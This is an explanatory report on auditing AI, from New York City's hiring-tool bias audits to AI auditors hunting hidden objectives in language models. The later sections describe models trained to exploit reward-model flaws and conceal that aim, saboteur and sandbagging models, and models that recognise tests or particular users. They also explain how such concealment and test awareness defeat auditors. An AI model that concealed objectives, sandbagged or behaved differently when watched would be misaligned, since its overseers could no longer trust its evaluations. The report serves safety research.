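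Missing answers are a more common problem. The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' sex or race. This prevents one source of error, but it leaves out everyone who declined to answer. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* applicants of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

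s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose the employer that selected 60 of 200 women also assessed 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's rate could be as low as 24% or as high as 44%. With the men's rate held at 45%, the impact ratio could range from 0.53 to 0.98.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, they counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-wage work.

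The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might have sent its notices by email. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many others are breaking the law.

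The published results were also suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Not publishing would be rational, because a discrimination lawsuit based on the published figures could cost more than a year of the maximum daily penalty for one violation, which comes to $547,500.

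Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, since an audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and one low figure is enough. They also found basic faults:

| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
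|---|---|
| Some applicants' sex or race was missing | 83% |
| No identifiable date when the employer began using the tool | 86% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so a ratio cannot exceed 1. A ratio above 1 means that the auditor divided by the wrong group's rate, often because auditors disagreed about which small groups to count. In the audits that stated how many people had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those people belonged to the group in question. Gerchick and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic. If the people with missing data resembled the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

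Some companies claimed far more than their audits could support. Such an audit can show at most that a ratio had a certain value on certain data, but one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read procedures, made test complaints and repeated some of the city's checks. They concluded that enforcement was ineffective.

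The city relies mostly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls to 311, its public information line, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. Even if every call got through, the city would miss many violations, because applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to call.

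The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The comparison is good evidence that the city overlooked faults in published audits. But all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so it can't show how many employers unlawfully published nothing.

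The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use technical experts from another city agency and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law doesn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does.

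The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still described the same basic requirements in August 2026. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers. In November, WilmerHale's law firm alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under Commissioner Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The forecast covers the department in general, so it is only weak evidence that hiring tools will receive more attention.

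### Why fairness measures conflict

While the city was drafting its rule, one commenter criticised the impact ratio for treating any difference between groups as bias without checking whether the scores are valid. A valid score measures what it should, such as the ability to do the job. Better enforcement would not answer this objection, which appears in the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*.

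Measures that do take ability into account can conflict with equal selection rates, as the loan scorer showed, and also with each other. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. A tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in group A, which makes 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people. Half of group A moves forward, and 80% of those selected are qualified. The table shows what happens if the employer uses different cut-off scores for group B:

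| Cut-off for group B | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Impact ratio | Share of those selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both groups the same error rates | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 0.64 | 50% |
| Gives both groups the same selection rate | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 1.00 | 36% |
| Makes selection equally reliable in both groups | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 0.20 | 80% |

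Each cut-off satisfies one definition of fairness and violates the other two. With equal error rates, a qualified person has the same chance of being selected in either group, but the tool fails the four-fifths rule. With equal selection rates, an unqualified person in group B is twice as likely to be selected as one in group A. With equal reliability, a manager can trust selections from either group equally, but a qualified person in group B is half as likely to be selected as one in group A.

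A better choice of cut-off would not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Then:

selection rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

share of those selected who are qualified = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If *p* differs between two groups but *t* and *f* do not, the selection rates are equal only when *t* equals *f*, so the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. If the tool selects some qualified people, its selections are equally reliable for both groups only when *f* is zero, so it never selects an unqualified person. Real tools rarely meet either condition.

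The example also assumes that someone knows who is qualified. Employers know as little about the people they rejected as the bank does about those it refused. If they use managers' past ratings instead, any prejudice in those ratings affects the measure. An impact ratio has the advantage that it can be calculated without this information, but it cannot distinguish a tool that is biased against group B from an accurate tool that reflects unequal access to training.

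Someone therefore has to tell the auditor which measure to use before the audit begins. Otherwise, the employer could calculate all three and publish the one that looks best. Local Law 144 specifies the measure, so audits under it are comparable in that respect.

### Ethical requirements that no ratio captures

With enough applicants, a tool that rejected people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, but few applicants would call it fair. They might want to be judged on things that matter for the job and that they can influence, and to be able to challenge mistakes. Checking requirements like these takes a different kind of evidence from an impact ratio.

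*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) adapts the *assurance case*, a method from safety engineering, for this purpose. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Britain's offshore oil industry had to adopt safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The engineer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims, stating the reasoning that connects them, and keeps dividing until evidence can support each one.

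In the ethical version, the main claim is that the people affected by a system could not reasonably reject the decision to use it. Four principles support this claim. The system should benefit people, avoid causing unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits and burdens fairly. A fifth principle, transparency, ensures that others have the information to assess the argument.

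Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary driverless taxi service in a city centre. The team first lists everyone affected, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers, the operator and existing taxi drivers. For each group, it identifies the benefits, then the possible harms, and how likely and important each one is. It also asks whether the service manipulates or deceives people, whether they can consent to it, and whether someone can stop a car that malfunctions. The team records the results in three tables and uses them to judge how fairly the service treats each group.

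That judgement has three steps. First, the team looks for groups that bear risks without any benefit, such as taxi drivers who lose their jobs without compensation, and changes the plan if it finds one. It then checks whether the service would make existing inequalities worse, for example by giving low-income residents longer journeys to affordable transport. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups compare their intuitions about the plan with ethical principles and practical facts, and revise the plan until everyone can accept it without an unpalatable compromise. They might accept the service only if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service when air quality falls below an agreed level.

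An auditor could check a good deal of such an argument, though some questions would remain:

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians benefit from safer streets | Accident records before and after launch | How much the improvement matters |
| The cars' cameras do not unjustifiably invade privacy | What the cameras record, who can see it, and when the operator deletes it | How much recording people should have to tolerate |
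| People can stop a malfunctioning car | A trial with people who have had no training | Whether bystanders have consented to the remaining risk |
| Taxi drivers receive fair compensation | Whether the operator paid for the promised retraining | Whether retraining makes up for a lost job |

An argument of this kind can serve as the system model for an audit. The auditor could check the minutes to see whether taxi drivers' representatives attended the discussions and what they objected to. The auditor can also look for gaps in the argument, such as an affected group that nobody listed or a claim without evidence.

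But people using the structure must still make the judgements themselves, and two honest teams could disagree about the same evidence. Porter and colleagues warn against using it as a checklist or automating it, and they recommend including an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to prevent the most powerful groups from dominating the discussion. Their definition of acceptability depends on what people could *reasonably* reject, so neither a driver's refusal nor a signature settles the matter.

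The method is also untested in this form. The taxi service is hypothetical, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of the benefits, psychological harms and limits on autonomy that the argument relies on. They also leave open whether the list of affected people should include, for example, the miners who supply metals for the cars, or future generations. If a company keeps the list narrow, it may have good evidence for every claim in its argument and still leave out the people with the strongest objections.

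## AI models as auditors: the search for planted objectives

A hiring tool takes a fixed set of facts and returns a score, so an auditor can count its decisions. A language model accepts any text and may respond with advice, code or an action such as deleting a file. As with images, it has far too many possible inputs to test, and some faults appear only after several exchanges or with one type of user.

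Auditors therefore use AI models to search for faults. People still do much of this work, some of them inside AI companies. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of AI development and soaring computing costs were putting them under pressure. An AI auditor can hold hundreds of conversations at once. It can also repeat an investigation with no memory of what it found before, which no person can do.

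### From a requirement to a reviewed finding

Suppose the bank's assistant also answers applicants' questions, and the bank requires that it never encourage anyone to misstate their income. An automated audit of this requirement has five steps:

1. A person writes down the requirement and what would violate it. Advising an applicant to count a hoped-for bonus as salary might be a violation, while explaining which kinds of income the bank accepts is not.
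2. An AI auditor invents scenarios, such as an applicant who earns slightly too little, and plays the applicant.
3. The assistant replies, and software keeps a transcript of the conversation and of anything else the assistant does.
4. Another AI model, the judge, scores each transcript against the written requirement.
5. A person reads the transcripts with the worst scores and a sample of the others, and decides which contain violations.

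A gap in the written requirement affects every later step. If the requirement covers only direct advice, the judge may pass an indirect reply such as "many people round up".

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

A judge can miss violations and can also flag acceptable conversations. Suppose the AI auditor holds 10,000 conversations with the assistant, and 1% of them contain a violation. The judge flags 90% of the violations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the acceptable conversations (its specificity):

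| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No violation | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged conversations, about 15%, contain a violation. The judge makes few mistakes on any one type of conversation, but there are 99 acceptable conversations for every violation, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. An auditor who used the share of conversations flagged as the violation rate would report 5.85% instead of the true 1%.

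If the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, they can correct the flagged share *f*:

violation rate = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01

When violations are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the specificity were really 94%, the judge would flag 6.84% of the conversations, and an auditor who still assumed 95% would estimate a violation rate of about 2.2%, more than double the estimate that the correct specificity would give.

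Human review removes the false alarms. A person who spends five minutes on each transcript could read the 585 flagged ones in about 49 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. But the ten missed violations are among the transcripts the judge passed. If the person also read 500 of those transcripts, chosen at random, they would have only about a 42% chance of finding even one violation.

Even with a perfect judge, the measured violation rate would apply only to the invented scenarios. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, advises caution about the frequencies from its own searches, because the searches are designed to find failures and often use details tailored to particular models. The bank therefore could not assume that the same percentage of its customers would receive bad advice.

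Testing whether a whole audit works requires a model with a known fault, just as measuring a judge's sensitivity requires conversations known to contain violations.

### A hidden objective planted on purpose

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* explains the set-up and includes interviews with two of the researchers.

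The planted objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score an AI model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. The researchers taught Claude about 52 invented flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit the flaws even when the result was worse for the user, and then to conceal this objective when asked about it. Someone chatting with the model might notice chocolate in odd places without guessing that the model's strange computer code had the same cause.

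Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to find the objective despite extensive efforts.

The concealment training had covered only the model's role as an assistant, so when the researchers made the model write the user's next message instead, it sometimes revealed its hidden objective. They also used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and found features linked to the objective that were active even during harmless questions. Access to training data was valuable because the researchers had planted the objective partly through documents that described the invented flaws.

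The result gives limited support to the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. The study had only one model and only one team without deeper access, and that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. Their model also exploited five flaws they had left out of the second stage of training, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of behaviors. After concealment training, it almost never revealed the objective, even to an AI auditor that already had that information.

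They also tried making the model write the user's next message. In the original experiment, this revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, so an auditor who drew 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of seeing it at least once. The technique essentially failed on the new model. A sparse autoencoder found a feature that was active when the model exploited several different flaws, but the researchers did not test whether this clue would lead an auditor to the answer.

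When an audit of an ordinary model finds no hidden objective, the model may not have one or the auditors may have missed it. If researchers plant an objective, they know what the auditors should find, and an audit that finds nothing has failed. But a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

### From human teams to auditing agents

People can take part in such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI auditors that could repeat the tests many times:

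| AI auditor | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Discover the objective from the March experiment | Succeeded in 13% of attempts |
| Evaluation writer | Build a test that separates models with a stated behaviour from models without it | Succeeded in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for any worrying behaviour | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

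The investigator often fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. To succeed, the investigator needed tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data, so these success rates do not apply to an outsider who can only chat with the model. The rates may also be too high, because the researchers had used the same test while developing the investigator.

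The evaluation writer failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent produced many transcripts that were only potentially worrying, and a person had to read them, so its seven discoveries do not show that it could complete an audit alone.

Later in 2025, Anthropic released an open-source AI auditor called Petri. Petri develops a person's short "seed" instructions into conversations with the tested model, and each conversation receives scores for qualities such as how concerning it is. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested how well Anthropic's own version of Petri worked as part of a pre-release audit.

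The experiment used five versions of Claude. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two had not. Petri held about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. One of the researchers, who did not know which versions were which, then had two hours to identify those that had learned sabotage. This researcher does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. Petri's overall report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The transcripts contained evidence against the other two saboteurs, and the individual transcript scores almost always flagged it, but averaging hid it. For example, three transcripts with a score of 10 on a ten-point scale raise the average of 2,100 transcripts by only 0.014. The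 researcher found the evidence by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading all 2,100 at ten minutes each would have taken 350 hours.

The test also shows that a judge's false alarms depend on the standard it is given. A judge model asked to find any flaw that might indicate sabotage flagged some replies from the two harmless versions. When asked for clear signs, such as destruction that could not be a mistake, it flagged none of their replies. However, this stricter standard also lets a careful saboteur go undetected.

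This was an easy case because none of the three saboteurs had learned to avoid detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which some of five models deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A test on a single planted objective may favour whichever tools happen to suit that model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

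The researchers taught each of fourteen behaviours in two ways, through conversations that demonstrated it and through documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination.

An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most of the time it had one extra tool as well. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a judge model considered any of the ten correct:

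| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many text fragments for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up many conversations in which the tested model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many openings that the tested model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

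Most of the improvement came from having another model prepare varied inputs. When the AI auditor had to prepare the inputs itself, these techniques gave no benefit, partly because the auditor didn't use them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the auditor never tried it.

Petri helped the AI auditor recognise some behaviours but made it worse at recognising others. For a model that agreed with users' mistakes, the auditor succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 without them. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. The auditor relied too much on the summaries and asked the model fewer questions of its own. The researchers used the first version of Petri with its standard seeds, which focus on a narrow set of scenarios, so an auditor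 who wrote suitable seeds might do better. Honesty steering created false leads because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

How the models were trained mattered as much as the tools. Across all the tools, the AI auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, trained only on documents and examples of concealment. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and with KTO, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool raised that rate by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model with an accidental hidden objective, so an auditor cannot assume that the higher rate applies.

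AuditBench also does not measure the rate of false alarms. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and a run can count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. In a real audit, nobody could tell the auditor which guess was right. Testing the AI auditor on a separate set of models without planted behaviours would show how often it makes a convincing accusation against a harmless model.

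### Reading a model's internal activity

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that tries to turn a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes text, into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained tools recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

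The company tried the tool on a model from the hidden-objective experiment. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with the tool but without access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools for examining the model's internals. The improvement matters because real training data might contain no obvious trace of a fault, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

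The descriptions can also be false. One mentioned a white jacket that was not in the text the model was processing. An auditor can catch that mistake by reading the text, but cannot check a description of the model's motives this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

### Judging documents, and keeping track of the judge

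An AI auditor can also read documents, for instance to decide whether the bank's technical documentation satisfies the AI Act. AIReg-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, compares language models' answers to such questions with those of legal experts, using documentation for invented AI systems. Agreement with the experts would suggest that a model can apply the law to a written description, but it could not show that the description is true.

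A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when nearly all the documents are acceptable, as in the TERE4AI evaluation. To measure sensitivity, a benchmark needs many documents that violate the law, some of them subtly. If an auditor then used the judge in a market where violations were rare, most of the flagged companies might be innocent, which is the same problem as with the bank's assistant.

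An AI auditor's accuracy may change without notice, because a supplier can replace the underlying model and keep the same product name. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues applied the earlier work on Trustworthy AI Posture to this problem in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (September 2026). Their example is RepoAudit, an AI auditor that searches code for bugs. A company can use RepoAudit's findings to decide whether to accept a change to its software.

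Their system links each piece of evidence about RepoAudit to the conditions that produced it, including the model, the instructions and the code examined. The researchers ran RepoAudit 40 times with each of two OpenAI models on a small test of one type of bug. When they switched models, the system stopped relying on evidence from the previous model and changed its verdict to "inconclusive" until it had suitable new evidence. The company's policy then determines whether to hold the software change or let it through as a recorded exception. When they kept the evidence but applied a stricter policy, the verdict changed from "pass with exceptions" to "fail".

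The system needed at most 1.1 milliseconds to update one verdict after a policy change and 1.62 seconds to update 1,000, well within the researchers' five-second limit. These figures measure how quickly the system rechecks stored evidence, not how many bugs RepoAudit finds. The method addresses the AI auditor's identity and whether it is up to date, but a company would still need to test the auditor on known bugs to learn whether to trust its findings.

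### When the model recognises who is asking

The AuditBench model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback was deliberately trained to do so. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published evidence that ordinary models also respond differently to particular people. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the general public. The identities reached the model as they might in normal use, since the programming tool Claude Code includes the user's email address in the model's input.

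The tasks were unrelated to the user. When the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve difficult problems. It also graded other answers lower, by an average of 0.11 points out of 10. These averages are small, but the effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

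The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Askell's name lowered this kind of confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the decrease was statistically significant in 16. In a full test on another company's model, GLM-5.2, different names had the largest effects, so auditors can't solve the problem by avoiding a short list of names.

Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that had shown an effect in a small trial, so their results probably overstate the effect on audit tasks in general. They dropped several tasks that had shown no effect and seemed to have clearer right answers, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts contained a form of cheating. On average, models were also no less likely to refuse well-known AI figures, and the researchers judged the differences relatively benign.

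A behavioural test shows what a model does under test conditions, so it supports a claim about customers only if the model would behave the same way with them. Suppose the bank's assistant gives bad advice in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The audit will find a rate of about 0.1%. Running ten times as many tests will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be about 0.1%. The statistical bounds used in security testing also fail here, because they assume that the tests resemble real use.

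There is evidence that models recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that this recognition partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Using a tool that describes activations, Anthropic later found signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases in one trial about destructive actions, although Claude never mentioned the suspicion. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

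The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting test material to be more realistic reduced the signs of suspicion in the model's activations. Anthropic added measures for realism to Petri 2.0 in January 2026, along with 70 new scenarios. The work of Zhong and colleagues suggests also repeating the same test under different user identities, because tests with invented names and companies can miss behaviour that depends on real ones. At the bank, an auditor could submit questions from ordinary customer accounts and from an account at a known audit firm, then compare the results.

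Auditors can also look for suspicion directly, but a model's written reasoning is a poor source of evidence for it. In the main Claude experiments, the reasoning mentioned a possible test in 1.5% of trials and the user's identity in 0.84%, far too rarely to explain the differences in behaviour. The newest Claude and GPT models mentioned either in fewer than 3% of cases, while several older models did so much more often. Descriptions of a model's activations may reveal more, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm these descriptions by observing the model's beliefs.

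The judge needs similar precautions, because its grades may depend on whose account runs the audit. Asking the judge to be objective reduced the difference in grades without removing it. Detailed grading instructions worked better. Three of the four sets that Zhong and colleagues tried removed the difference, but the longest did not.

An auditor may insert words into a model's earlier replies to see how it continues, as several of the AuditBench tools do. A model that noticed this could change its behaviour. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models can tell that someone has inserted or edited their replies in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. An auditor can reduce this risk by confirming an important finding in a conversation where the model wrote all of its own replies.

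## Auditing a whole company: METR at Anthropic

The experiments with planted objectives tested AI auditors on one model at a time. A company such as Anthropic has many models, including public products, versions only employees can use, and others still in training. It also controls the computers that hold the weights, and its managers decide which risks to accept. An auditor who is right about one model can therefore still give outsiders a false picture of the company.

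Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. The auditor treats part of an organisation, or a simplified version of it, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

### How a sound finding can mislead

The simplest way to make this error is to examine only the best-behaved system. Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot with strict filters and gives its engineers a coding agent without filters. An auditor who tests the chatbot learns nothing about the agent, which may be able to change the company's source code. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a model the company never releases can cause harm.

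A configuration can also change after the audit. If the chatbot had no internet access during the audit and the company later lets it browse websites and send emails, its weights are the same, but it can do things the auditor never observed.

Parts of a system that are safe alone may be unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but can't send messages, while another can send messages but can't open the files. Each passes an audit for leaks. If the company then gives them a shared notepad, the first can copy a secret into it and the second can send it to a stranger.

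Finally, a company may protect its product well but its weights badly, and a test of the product would not reveal this. A filter that blocks 99.9% of requests for help with a cyberattack is useless against a thief who copies the weights and runs the model without it. If 40 employee accounts can copy the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance of being hacked in a year, the chance that at least one is hacked that year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%.

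Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. They name four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures such as stolen weights, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be broad and still shallow. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much confidence an audit supports:

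| Level | What the auditor does | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses mainly the properties of a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | The best of existing practice, and a recommended starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
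| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the company's relevant systems, processes and risks more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does all this and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Deeper access makes leaks more likely. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting this risk by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could also summarise documents that the auditors are not allowed to see directly.

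Only the highest level aims to exclude deliberate deception, because that requires evidence the company could not have prepared. Suppose a company says it is training three models but is hiding a fourth. Its documents, logs and staff interviews could all be consistent with three. To rule out a fourth, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power. If its processors ran for a combined 100 million hours in a quarter and the known models explain 92 million, the auditor would need to find out what used the other 8 million. The auditor would also need to confirm that the total includes every data centre, which they can't do through an employee account on the company's network.

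### Amodei's proposal

The Anthropic case began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

A promise to slow down is hard to verify from outside. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko describes Amodei's answer, which is that companies should have outside evaluators working inside them. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the access would be permanent.

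Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

*Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026) summarises interviews in which outside researchers told the news site TechCrunch what they might gain. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wanted to know whether an AI had ever tried to undermine its own safety training during that training. At present, Meinke said, the public has to trust companies to look for this and report it honestly. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI suggested comparing saved versions of a model from different stages of training to find when a worrying behaviour first appeared. An auditor who sees only the finished model cannot do either check,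 and both matter more as models get better at recognising tests.

The researchers also wanted the details settled, preferably by law, because otherwise they might become contractors working on the companies' terms. That same week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

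### The dispute over publication

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

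The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One of these people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, said such disputes are hard to resolve because the information that reveals a model's risks can also be valuable intellectual property.

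Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended removing material to protect confidential information. Anthropic's approval of reports is compatible with Amodei's promise only if the company uses it to remove confidential information and never to change or block a conclusion.

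### The terms of METR's access

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models. The announcement came after Anthropic signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

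Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

Anthropic can still require redactions. In Amodei's proposal, the company could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The exception for proprietary information is the weak point, since almost everything inside an AI company could be called proprietary.

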